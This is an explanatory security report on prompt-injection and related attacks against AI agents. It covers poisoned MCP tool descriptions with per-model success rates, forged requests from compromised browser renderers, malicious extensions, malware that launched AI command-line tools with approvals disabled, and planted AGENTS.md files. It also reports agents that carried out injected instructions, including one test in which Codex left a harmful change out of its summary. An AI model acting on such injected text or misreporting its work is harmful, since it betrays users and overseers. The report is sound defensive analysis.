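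Disguising the instructions did not help the attackers much. Instructions written in invisible characters failed in all 209 tests, while ordinary poisoned tool descriptions succeeded 27.2% of the time.

The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the twelve set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The exceptions had accidental causes:

- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 attacks that copied a legitimate tool's name.
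- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call, although the model still asked for it.
- smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as program code, which seems to make the attacks easier.

Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports about these weaknesses with four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on information exactly as the server supplied it. Microsoft replied that the attacker must already control a server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said the protection against rug pulls is "host-side review of tool calls". Only deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, promised a change, to its documentation.

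The companies have a point, since a user who connects a hostile server has let the attacker in. But users can rarely tell which servers are hostile, as the previous section showed, so someone else has to limit the damage once a server is connected. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) mapped existing defences for MCP and found that most concentrate on tools, with persistent gaps in host applications, network connections and the supply chain.

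### How well current models resist

The model mattered far more than the framework. The table shows some results from tests Shaikh and Montaruli ran in July 2026.

| Model | Successful attacks | Tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 22 | 534 | 4.1% |
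| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

*Weighing the Envelope* reports that in MCPTox the more capable models were often easier to exploit. In newer results, Anthropic's recent models resisted attacks much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did about twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think each company's effort on safety training explains more of these differences than model size or age does. This is plausible, although they did not examine any company's training.

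Every model faced the same attacks, which came from published techniques or extended them. A model could score well partly because it had seen similar attacks in training. A real attacker could also try a different attack after one failed.

AI companies' own tests do let attackers adapt. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on capabilities and safety tests, with its major models. In the summary of the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic says Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. According to the firm Digital Applied (2026), which cites the same card, adaptive attackers in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic has also run a live bug bounty, in which outsiders try to break the model.

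Progress in web browsing has been even faster. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the card for the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that attacks worked in one of 148 browser tests without extra safeguards, compared with 80% for Claude Opus 4.6. Safeguards outside the model cut the Opus 4.6 rate to about 7%, so a vulnerable model with good protection can still be fairly hard to attack.

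These browser tests put the hostile text in content such as websites and emails. They are weaker evidence about hostile tool servers, especially if models give tool descriptions more authority than tool results, as Invariant Labs suspects. Fable 5's low rate on Shaikh and Montaruli's poisoned tools is therefore reassuring. But neither set of tests covers an attacker who owns a connected server and keeps rewriting its description until an attack works. Trail of Bits got past skill scanners with that kind of persistence, and there is no obvious reason to expect less of it from someone who writes a hostile tool server.

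There is less evidence about how OpenAI's and Google's models handle hostile tools. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 about 12% of the time, far more often than against the Claude models released around the same time. The only Google model Shaikh and Montaruli tested was Gemma, a small, freely downloadable model that isn't part of the company's main Gemini line. In Li and Gao's 2025 tests, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro followed a poisoned tool description in every run.

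### Asking the user

Human approval, often the only defence, has an advantage over the alternatives because it works even if nobody has spotted the hostile text. However a server influences the model, the result is usually a tool call, and the host application has access to that call's exact contents. In the email experiment, a user who saw the full recipient address could have stopped the attack. Approval is most useful when actions are rare and easy to judge, such as a $40 refund to a named customer.

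The host application has to show the call properly, though. In Invariant Labs' first experiments, Cursor's confirmation dialog hid the tool's inputs, including a stolen access key. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a one-word greeting, and the user had to scroll to see the chat history. Better design could fix both problems, for example by showing the whole message and warning the user if the number is not in their contacts.

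The way people use approvals is harder to fix. Trail of Bits points out that many coding tools let users turn approvals off, and that people tend to ask an agent for help with things they don't know well. A programmer new to a language may not recognise a harmful addition to a command. Trail of Bits calls the result "human-as-the-rubber-stamp".

Some attacks also show the user nothing suspicious. Li and colleagues discuss IsolateGPT, a research system that isolates tools and asks the user before giving a tool access to sensitive information. They argue that this works when a tool asks for something unrelated to the task, such as a weather tool that wants medical records. Their hostile tools ask for data that fits the task, so an ordinary user would probably say yes. False results are even harder for the user to notice. If the shop's agent recommends a refund because of a false note, the manager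 sees a reasonable refund to a real customer and approves it.

### Filtering descriptions

A filter checks tool descriptions before the model reads them and blocks any that look dangerous. It needs few resources and doesn't depend on the user's attention, but none of the frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study had one. Comparing each description with the approved version would also have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration.

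Shaikh and Montaruli tested a simple filter that checked tool descriptions for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It flagged 20 of their 45 attacks. In the other 25, the hostile text was outside the description or used wording that the filter's patterns did not cover. The filter also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. Six of those nine included advice to use a related tool instead, which is normal and useful.

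That last result shows why filtering is difficult. Good descriptions often mention other tools, and shadowing attacks do too, so a filter has to judge whether the advice is honest. A language model can judge meaning better than a list of patterns can. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses a language model to audit tool servers. A hostile description might prompt-inject the auditor too, so they had to design it to treat everything it reads as untrusted.

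Even a very good filter for tool descriptions would not catch what a server returns later. In tests that The Hacker News (2026) described in August, coding agents pieced together an instruction that was split between a tool's description and a result. Li and colleagues' helper tools are even harder to filter, because their descriptions can be accurate. The YouTube helper, for example, did prepare the string that its description said it would.

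Simple rules about names may be a better tradeoff. Pydantic AI stopped 14 of the 45 attacks by refusing duplicate tool names, without trying to interpret the text. An honest developer whose tool name clashes with another would have to rename the tool, which seems a minor inconvenience.

### Training models to refuse

Training has had the largest measured effect against poisoned descriptions. The same 45 attacks, run on the same frameworks, succeeded almost half the time against the weakest model and less than 0.5% of the time against the strongest. A trained model can also recognise an attack whose wording isn't on any filter's list. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 tests and cited the poisoned description as its reason. Switching to a more resistant model is probably the most effective single change the shop could make, and the staff could do it in an afternoon.

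Anyone relying on a model to resist these attacks is relying on something they can't check. Shaikh and Montaruli note that no model provider guarantees a level of resistance, and an update could change it. Recognising an attack also doesn't always stop the model from carrying it out. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A low average success rate can also mislead, because an attacker can reuse whichever method works rather than choosing at random.

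Training has done much less to protect models from false information. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 with 1.5% of the poisoned tools, but *TrustShiftProbe* misled it 70.9% of the time. The two benchmarks measure different harms, so both results can be right. Models have learned to resist instructions from tools, but they still have to rely on most of the facts tools return, or the tools would be useless.

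An easier option for the shop is to follow Trail of Bits' advice to disable any server not in active use. If the staff disconnected the note-taking server from the agent that issues refunds, the server's text would no longer enter that agent's context window, but they would have to keep their notes on repeat complaints some other way.

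## Does a browser protect an agent from web pages and extensions?

A browser only partly protects an agent from web pages and extensions. Browsers keep websites apart well, but an agent is useful largely because it carries information from one site to another, and the software that controls these agents often accepts commands without checking who sent them. Browsers protect agents less from extensions, since users routinely let extensions read and change pages.

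The shop could disconnect a tool server it didn't need, but an agent that reads web pages needs access to the web. Suppose the manager uses an agent to compare suppliers' prices online and draft orders, in a browser that is also logged in to the shop's email and bank. The agent might be built into the browser, as in Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and recent versions of Google Chrome. Researchers call these agentic browsers. Or the manager might install an agentic extension, which adds an agent to an ordinary browser.

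### How a browser separates websites

Chrome, Edge and many newer browsers are built on Chromium, an open-source project that Google leads. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* compares a modern browser to an operating system, because web pages are now programs. Chromium splits its work among many processes, each with its own memory. The browser process has broad privileges and manages the window, opens files and passes messages between the other processes. Most of the others are renderer processes, which run a page's code and determine what appears on the screen.

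A renderer runs in a sandbox with few privileges, so it can't open the manager's files itself. If a page needs something from outside the sandbox, its renderer has to send a message to the browser process, which allows or refuses the request.

Browsers separate websites with a basic rule called the same-origin policy, which stops a page's code from reading data that belongs to another origin. An origin is a combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port. So a supplier's page can't read the manager's email, even if both are open in neighbouring tabs.

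In early versions of Chromium, a page could share a renderer with frames it had embedded from other sites. An attacker who took over that renderer could get around the same-origin policy for everything inside it. Site isolation limits each renderer to one site and adds a barrier outside the renderer, because the browser process keeps its own record of which site each renderer serves. When a renderer requests cookies, which keep a user logged in, the browser process checks that record and refuses if the cookies belong to another site, regardless of what the request contains. Chromium also stops most of the sensitive downloads from other sites, such as pages and data records, from reaching the renderer.

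This protection varies by device. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome has isolated every site on desktop computers since version 67, and sites that users log in to on Android since version 77. It does not isolate sites on Android phones with little memory, or on iPhones, where Chrome has to use a different engine.

### Why Chromium plans for a compromised renderer

A renderer is large, complicated software that runs code from any website the user visits. A memory error in it can let a hostile page take control of the renderer. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that this will sometimes happen and lists what the attacker should still be unable to do, such as read another site's cookies or passwords, turn on the microphone without consent, or fake the origin of a message to an extension. Chromium treats a newly discovered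 way to do any of these things as a security bug.

This assumption is realistic. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined public records of Chrome's flaws from 2023 to 2025 and found about six memory-corruption flaws a month. On average, at least one flaw every two months let an attacker run code inside a renderer.

AI has since made finding flaws much faster. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the Chrome security team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. One bug that the team's AI tools found had been in the code for more than 13 years, and would have let a compromised renderer trick the browser process into reading local files. The number of fixes rose mostly because the search improved, and each fix makes Chrome safer. But attackers can use AI too, and they can study a published fix before it reaches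 users.

### Why agents strain this design

Lee and colleagues describe a user who asks BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise a news article in one tab and email the summary from Gmail in another. The agent has to read the first site, send its text to a model, and act on the second site as the user. Site isolation is meant to stop a news page from reaching into another site like this, but the agent can do so because it is designed to work across sites.

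In an ordinary browser, an attacker who has taken over a renderer needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox and reach other sites. Such flaws are hard to find. An agent can already reach those sites through the user's logins, so an attacker who can give it orders may not need the second flaw. The agent then becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority on an attacker's behalf.

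### What Lee and colleagues tested

The study, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, covered two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions. The extensions came from the top Chrome Web Store results for "AI agent" in October 2025 and from popular projects on GitHub. Sider had 6 million users, HARPA AI 400,000 and Magical 300,000. The researchers left out closed-source browsers because they are much harder to analyse, so we don't know from this study whether Comet, Atlas or Chrome's own agent has the same faults.

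Most of the nine agents had the same basic structure. The user types a request into a task panel. A background script, which runs in a separate process from any web page, receives the request, calls the model and directs the agent. The extension also puts a small program called a content script into each page to read or change it. The content script runs in the page's own renderer, so a page that takes over the renderer can send any message the content script could.

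Both of the study's attacks start when an agent visits the attacker's page, which uses a memory flaw to take over the renderer process displaying it. The researchers ran the attacks on an old version of Chromium with known flaws, so their experiments show what an attacker could do after a takeover but provide little evidence of how hard it would be to take over an up-to-date browser.

In the first attack, the compromised renderer sends the background script a message that looks like a request from the task panel. The background script passes it to the model as a new task. Training a model to distrust instructions from tools is unlikely to help much, because the text reaches the model as the user's request.

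In the second attack, the renderer requests data that the agent has stored, such as past conversations or the API key for the model, from the browser process. The browser process checks that the extension's content script is running in that renderer. The check passes because the script is running there, so the attacker gets the data.

| What the attacker could do | Agents affected, out of 9 |
|---|---|
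| Read other web pages through the agent | 8 |
| Make the agent open web addresses | 5 |
| Make the agent click buttons and type text | 3 |
| Use the chat history through the agent | 4 |
| Take the key to the model service from storage | 7 |
| Take the chat history from storage | 5 |
| Take the user's name or email address from storage | 3 |

All nine agents were vulnerable to at least one attack. A forged request could make an agent do anything its user could. WebPilot, which does little except summarise pages, resisted the forged requests but still leaked its key and chat history. Where the other agents avoided a particular harm, it was mostly because they lacked the feature it required.

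The researchers also combined these actions. On a test copy of HotCRP, a site where academics submit papers, they got BrowserOS to open a user's submission and send its abstract to the attacker. In another test, they took a user's chat history from the Nanobrowser extension and had the extension's agent use it to write a phishing email. The user had been looking for job candidates, so the email was about recruitment, and it came from the user's real Gmail account. When the researchers instead hid instructions in web pages, multi-step tasks failed.

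The paper's title overstates the result. Site isolation still worked as designed, and the mistakes that could leak a user's email were in the agents built on top of it. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research which found that site isolation had neutralised 94 reported bugs and increased memory use by 9% to 13%.

### Two mistakes and four repairs

Lee and colleagues trace the attacks to two root causes. The background scripts did not check where requests came from, and renderers had unrestricted access to the agents' stored data. In both cases, the developers seem to have assumed that only trusted parts of their own software would use these internal channels. The Chromium project had already warned in its guidance on processes that extensions should treat content scripts as less trustworthy.

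The researchers propose four defences:

1. The background script should accept a task only if it came from the task panel. The browser process labels each message with its true origin, using its own records, so a compromised renderer can't fake this.
2. Content scripts should have no direct access to the agent's storage. If they need something, the background script can give them items from a short approved list.
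3. The approved list should contain as little as possible. Sider let content scripts read the key to the model service just to check that a model was available, which the background script could have done.
4. The agent should check that what it is about to do still matches what the user asked for.

Developers can add the first two with little effort and without redesigning their products, but they have to apply them consistently. HARPA AI kept its data in a type of storage that web pages can't reach, but it also had a message channel that gave content scripts the data on request.

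The fourth defence is against hidden instructions in web pages, which can mislead an agent even if nobody has taken over a renderer. Nanobrowser and BrowserOS use a planner, which decides the next stage of a task, and a navigator, which chooses each click. Lee and colleagues kept web content away from the planner and had a second model check each action the navigator proposed against the plan and the user's request.

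They tested the defence on 100 web tasks with hidden instructions to open an unrelated address. Without the defence, the attack worked 89% of the time on BrowserOS and 52% on Nanobrowser. With it, no attack worked on either. The defence also changed how many of the 100 ordinary tasks each agent completed. BrowserOS completed 14, down from 20, and Nanobrowser completed 29, up from 27.

Lee and colleagues call BrowserOS's drop from 20 to 14 modest, but it is almost a third. With only 100 tasks, some of the difference could be chance. The perfect score against attacks also deserves some caution, because the researchers adapted their attacks to get past BrowserOS's existing protection but report none designed to fool the new checker. The checker reads the navigator's reasons for each action, and a hostile page can influence those reasons.

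The researchers reported the problems to the makers of all nine agents. When they wrote the paper, BrowserOS had fixed them and the other companies had not responded. BrowserOS then replaced the background script with a tool server on the user's own computer that receives requests from the task panel. Lee and colleagues found that a web page could send this server forged requests too. The new attack was easier than the original because it needed no memory flaw, so any page the user visited could try it. They do not report whether BrowserOS fixed this second problem.

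### What an extension may do

An extension must declare its permissions, and the user or an administrator accepts them when installing it. Extensions have more privileges than web pages but fewer than the browser. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that an extension may change pages but should not be able to control another extension or the browser.

An extension with permission to change pages can affect an agent without breaking any of these rules. It could alter the price on a supplier's page before the agent reads it, or add hidden instructions. Site isolation doesn't prevent this, because the extension's content script runs inside the supplier page's renderer with the user's permission. For the agent, the effect is much the same as a hostile tool server returning false data.

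In *AI sidebar spoofing*, Kaspersky describes this permission, access to all visited sites, as standard for extensions and thinks the request would almost never make a user suspicious. Kaspersky, which sells security software, says it has repeatedly found dozens of malicious or suspicious extensions in the official Chrome Web Store. Unit 42 has also seen rug pulls with extensions, in which attackers buy or hijack legitimate extensions and then send a malicious update to everyone who had installed them.

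### The flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel

Unit 42 found a way for an extension to exceed its permissions. Chrome has a side panel for Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The panel loads the same Gemini web app that anyone can open in a tab, but gives it extra powers, including reading local files, taking screenshots and using the camera and microphone.

Many extensions have permission to block or modify web traffic, which is how some ad blockers work. Chrome deliberately lets them do this to the Gemini app in an ordinary tab, where the app has no special powers. Chrome also let them do it in the panel, a flaw listed as CVE-2026-0628. A malicious extension could put its own code into the panel and use the panel's powers.

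The attack broke the assumption that only Google's code would run in the panel. The user only had to install the malicious extension and then open Gemini. Unit 42 showed Google that an ordinary extension could turn on the camera and microphone without asking, reach local files, take screenshots of any site with an encrypted connection, and show a phishing page inside the panel. Unit 42 does not report any attacks on real users. It told Google on 23 October 2025, and Google released a fix in early January 2026.

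The model was not involved in this attack, so training it could not have stopped the attack. Attackers have used extensions against browsers for years, but they can gain much more when the browser has an AI panel.

That fix dealt with one flaw, but researchers have found others. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reported that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's agentic extension. So although Lee and colleagues left out closed-source browsers, that is no reason to think those browsers are safe.

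### Fake assistant sidebars

An extension can also deceive the user without attacking the agent. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the browser-security company SquareX published a demonstration on 23 October 2025 in which a malicious extension drew a copy of Comet's assistant sidebar on the web page. The extension sent the user's questions to a real model and usually displayed the model's answers, but it changed the answers on certain topics.

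SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* gives three examples. In the first, a user asks how to sell cryptocurrency and gets a link to a fake login page. In the second, a user asks for file-sharing sites and is led to one that requests full access to their Gmail and Google Drive. In the third, a user asks how to install a program and gets instructions that are correct except for one line, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

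The attack relies on users assuming that an assistant that looks like part of the browser is part of it. It needs an extension that can access the pages the user visits and the browser's storage for extensions. SquareX says the attack also works on Brave, Edge and Firefox, and that early tests on Atlas succeeded. The company did not measure how many people the fake assistant would fool, and it sells a product that it says prevents the attack. Kaspersky described the method as only theoretical so far.

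No browser maker seems to have announced a fix, and a complete one is hard to imagine. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* says that trustworthy security indicators can appear only at the top of the window, because a web page controls everything below it. Browser makers could move part of the assistant's display to the top, where a page or content script can't imitate it, but users would still have to notice when it was missing.

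Avoiding extensions is easier. The manager could give the agent a separate browser profile with no extensions, logged in only to the suppliers' sites. This would prevent most of the extension attacks described here and keep the agent out of the shop's bank account. It would be slightly inconvenient, since the agent would need another login to use the manager's email.

### Chrome's design for its own agent

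On 8 December 2025, Google published *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), a plan for protecting the agent it was adding to Chrome. Parker accepts that the model that plans the agent's actions is inherently vulnerable to prompt injection, because it has to read web pages, so the plan relies on limits outside that model.

The first limit is on where the agent can go. For each task, Chrome keeps two lists of origins. The agent can read pages from the read-only origins, and it can also click and type on the read-writable ones. If the manager asked it to compare prices on a review site and order from a supplier, the review site could be read-only and the supplier read-writable. The email and bank sites would be on neither list. Chrome would not show the model content from unlisted origins, even in a frame on a permitted page, where advertisements often appear.

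A separate component, which Google calls a gating function, decides whether an origin is relevant to the task. It never reads web content, so a hostile page can't influence it directly. The planning model can propose a new origin but can't add one itself. Chrome also requires any web address the model writes to be a known, public one, because an attacker could otherwise have the model hide private data in an address and then open that address.

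The second limit applies to the agent's actions. A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, examines each proposed action and blocks it if it doesn't serve the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action, without the untrusted page content. Google based the critic partly on CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind. The critic has less information than the planner, but its job is simpler. If it keeps rejecting actions, the agent can return control to the user.

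The third limit is that Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The model never sees the password. Chrome also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages. Recognising that an unfamiliar button completes a purchase is harder than checking a list, and Parker says only that the agent "will try" to stop there.

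Chrome also scans for prompt injection on every page the agent reads, and Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches of these boundaries.

### What Google has put into practice

Parker describes the critic, the confirmations and the page scanner as working parts of Chrome. The origin limits were less complete. The first version tracked only the read-writable list, so it lacked the planned distinction between sites where the agent could act and sites it could only read. Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tightening them, which is reasonable because an overly strict list would keep interrupting the user.

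According to *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026), the agent had not reached even preview users by mid-January 2026. By 17 April, Google had launched it as "auto browse". Bawa (2026) writes in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the team was adjusting the defences based on real use and had built more sets of attacks to test them. Google was also starting to use Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, to rewrite the code that enforces site isolation.

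*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) again describes the critic, the limits on origins and the human approvals. Chrome's history now labels pages that the agent visited in the background, and companies can manage the permissions of their employees' extensions. Berschadski does not mention the separate read-only list, so it is unclear whether Google has added it.

Google has since offered auto browse to paying users in India on desktop and Android, according to *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026). Android has only partial site isolation, so the agent's own limits matter more there.

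None of these posts gives the rate at which attacks get past the defences. Google uses that rate internally to judge each change, and publishing it would let outsiders compare Chrome with other agents.

### Which attacks the design addresses

| Attack | Does Chrome's design address it? |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a web page | Yes, this is its main purpose |
| False information in a web page | Mostly not |
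| Forged requests from a compromised renderer | Only in part |
| Theft of an agent's stored data | No |
| Hijacking of the Gemini panel | No, Google fixed the flaw separately |
| Fake sidebars | No, the real agent is not involved |

The critic and the origin limits compensate for each other's weaknesses against hidden instructions. Suppose a fake customer review on a supplier's site contains an instruction to email the shop's accounts to a stranger. The supplier's site is on the list because the task requires it, so the origin limits let the agent read the review. But the email site isn't on the list, and the critic should detect that sending an email is unrelated to ordering kettles. The protection is weaker if the task involves email, since the design lets data flow from any permitted site to any writable one.

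WebMCP, a proposed standard, would also give websites a new way to influence agents by letting a web page offer tools directly to a browser's agent. *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (Montti, 2026) reports that Chrome's guidance warns about manipulation through these tools. WebMCP could bring tool poisoning to the web without anyone having to install a tool server. Chrome's plan partly covers tools by separating calls that read from calls that write and checking that each suits the task.

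The critic can't do much about false information. If a page shows the wrong price, ordering from that supplier still looks like what the manager wanted.

Forged requests are a more serious problem for this design, because the critic and the gating function both judge actions against the user's request. If an attacker could forge that request, as Lee and colleagues did with other agents, the critic would approve the attacker's actions and the gating function would allow the sites needed for them. Only the confirmations would probably stop a payment or a message. The critic and the gating function therefore depend on Chrome knowing that a request really came from the user. Chromium's browser process can verify where a message came from, and Google's developers are probably more careful about this than the makers of small extensions. But the Gemini panel was supposed to be protected from extensions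 too, and nobody has published a test of forged requests against Chrome's agent.

Even a perfect check on messages would not stop a program that runs under the manager's own account. Browser makers exclude this kind of attacker from their threat models.

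## What can other programs on the same device do to an agent?

On a desktop computer, a program that runs under the same account as an agent can usually read the agent's keys, change its instructions, and start it with a task chosen by the attacker. Phones isolate apps from each other much better, but a hostile app can exploit the way a phone agent moves from one app to another.

### What programs under one account can reach

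Desktop operating systems mainly protect users from one another. They mostly don't consider which program is opening a file, so every program running under one account has much the same access. If the shop manager installs a free tool for resizing product photos, that tool can open nearly every file the agent can.

macOS is somewhat stricter. It asks the user before an app first reads certain folders, such as Documents or Downloads. But programs that the user starts from a terminal window share whatever access the terminal has, and these prompts don't cover the hidden folders where coding agents usually keep their settings.

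| What the agent uses | What another program could learn | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Keys to the model, the payment service and other accounts | Which account the agent uses |
| Settings | Which tool servers the agent starts | Add a server, or turn off approval prompts |
| Instruction files | How the staff want the agent to work | The standing orders that the model reads |
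| Saved memory | Notes from earlier sessions | Add false notes that the model later relies on |
| Logs | Past conversations, sometimes with customer data | The record of what the agent did |
| Local network ports | Whatever a tool server returns | Send the tool server requests of its own |

Changing an agent's data can do more lasting harm than stealing it. A stolen key stops working once the shop replaces it, while a false note in the agent's memory keeps influencing the agent until somebody finds it. If the manager looks into a wrongful refund, the logs may not help, because the attacker could have edited them.

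Account permissions don't cover local network ports, which programs on one computer use to exchange data. If a tool server listens on a port and doesn't require a credential, even a program under a different account can usually connect. A running program's memory is harder to reach, since macOS and some versions of Linux restrict access to it even between programs under the same account.

Instruction files are specific to agents. A coding agent reads these text files when it starts work in a folder, and they give it standing instructions, such as which tests to run. The common format is AGENTS.md. Anthropic's Claude Code has its own format, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md in folders without a CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). One planted AGENTS.md file can therefore reach several companies' agents.

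### Malware that used its victims' AI tools

Developers download Nx, a tool for building software, about 4 million times a week. On 26 August 2025, somebody used a stolen credential to publish a version that ran a data-stealing script as soon as a developer installed it. In *s1ngularity*, written for the security company StepSecurity, Kurmi (2025) counts eight malicious versions of the main package over about five hours and 20 minutes.

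The script ran on macOS and Linux with the developer's permissions. It collected GitHub and npm credentials, keys for logging in to other computers, and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for installed command-line AI tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it started the tool with approval prompts switched off and asked it to search the disk for sensitive files. Kurmi describes this as the first known case of malware using developers' AI tools to find and steal data.

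The attack broke the assumption that whoever starts an agent on the user's computer is the user. The AI step worked only if the developer had one of the three tools installed and ready to use. Kurmi does not report how often the tools complied, or how many files they found that the script would have missed, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. The script already had permission to search the disk itself, but its author may have used the AI tools because a request in plain English is easier to write than a good search program and probably looks less suspicious to a scanner.

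The script posted the stolen data in thousands of public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts. Two days later, attackers used the leaked credentials to make private repositories public. Some victims had never installed Nx directly. Their code editor add-on, Nx Console, fetched the newest version of Nx to check its version number, which triggered the script.

The npm registry removed the malicious versions of Nx about four hours after the first one appeared, and GitHub hid the repositories of stolen data the next morning. npm then required two-factor login for all Nx maintainers and stopped accepting the kind of credential the attacker had used to publish. These changes make it harder to release another malicious version of Nx, but they would not stop other malware from starting an AI tool.

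### Instructions planted in the Downloads folder

In the Nx case, the attacker's code was already running when it used the AI tools. In another case, reported in October 2026, the attacker may have needed only a text file. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

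*Forever* suggests that a web page could have put the text file in the Downloads folder. A page can save a file there without a click and choose its name. Operating systems block a downloaded program until the user approves it, but they don't apply that check to text files, because text files used to be harmless. *Forever* describes a page built to show that this route works.

The security engineer David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that nobody knows whether the real attacker took this route. David also describes a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file and showed only a download notification, while Brave asked the user first.

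The attack violated the assumption that users control the contents of the folders where they start an agent. The attacker must get the file onto the computer, and the user must start an agent in Downloads. People do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. For the attack to work on OpenAI's agent Codex, Codex must also trust the folder, which it does once the user has worked there, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*.

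Forever tested the attacker's file on Codex, and the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Codex changed its own settings, then fetched the package. Most attempts used a harmless substitute for the package, and the researchers ran the real one once, inside an isolated virtual machine. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would have run the attacker's program, whichever folder the user opened.

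The researchers used a different file to persuade Claude Code to send its traffic to a server they controlled, which exposed the user's login token. This worked about half the time, and Markovic reports that they found Claude much harder to fool. The two rates aren't a fair comparison of the products, because the files and the harms were different.

Forever's evidence that the problem is widespread is weaker. Forever says about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads, but the summary at the top of the same report says half of companies have employees who run these assistants at all. Both versions seem to count companies, so one employee may be enough for a company to be counted. It is also unclear how much damage the real attack would have done. David says the package belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file relied on a macOS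 feature.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Neither company seems to have announced a fix. But a company that sells monitoring benefits if a problem can't be patched, and a partial fix looks possible. Browsers on Windows and macOS label the files they download, including text files. A host application could check for that label and ask the user before following an instruction file from the internet. This wouldn't catch every file, because the label can disappear when somebody unpacks or copies one, but it should catch a file that a web page has just saved.

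### Folders the user has already trusted

Instruction and settings files can change in ordinary project folders too. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, reports that when a user approves a folder in Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI, the approval also covers every later change to the folder's files by any contributor. In its example, a developer fetches the latest version of a shared project and starts the agent as usual. If a contributor has added something hostile, the attacker's program runs within seconds, with no new approval prompt.

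Mindgard reported this to the three companies in February 2026, and all of them closed the reports. Anthropic and OpenAI classed the problem as informational and Google marked it "Won't Fix", according to another article by Antunovic, *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. The companies consider the behaviour intended because the user chose to trust the folder.

This is the same problem as a rug pull by a tool server, and a similar fix should work. The host application could record a fingerprint of the files that can start programs or instruct the agent, and prompt the user again when one of them changes. Developers might fetch new code several times a day, but these files rarely change, so the extra prompts should be tolerable.

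A code library that the agent installs can also write these files. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, describes a test in which a hostile library checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file led Codex to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summary.

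Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, has its own settings files. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws in seven coding agents that let a project from someone else run commands through these settings. Four of the flaws had no patch when the article appeared in September.

Google Cloud warns in its guidance on coding agents that a hostile instruction file can be free of malicious code. Scanners may therefore miss it for the same reason they missed AIR's skill.

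### Why browser makers exclude local attackers

Browser makers have long held a similar position to the one the agent companies took with Mindgard. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* puts attackers who can run software under the user's account outside Chrome's threat model, the list of attackers Chrome tries to withstand. Microsoft takes the same position for Edge, which encrypts saved passwords on disk. The encryption protects them from someone who steals the laptop, but Microsoft accepts that malware running as the user can still get them.

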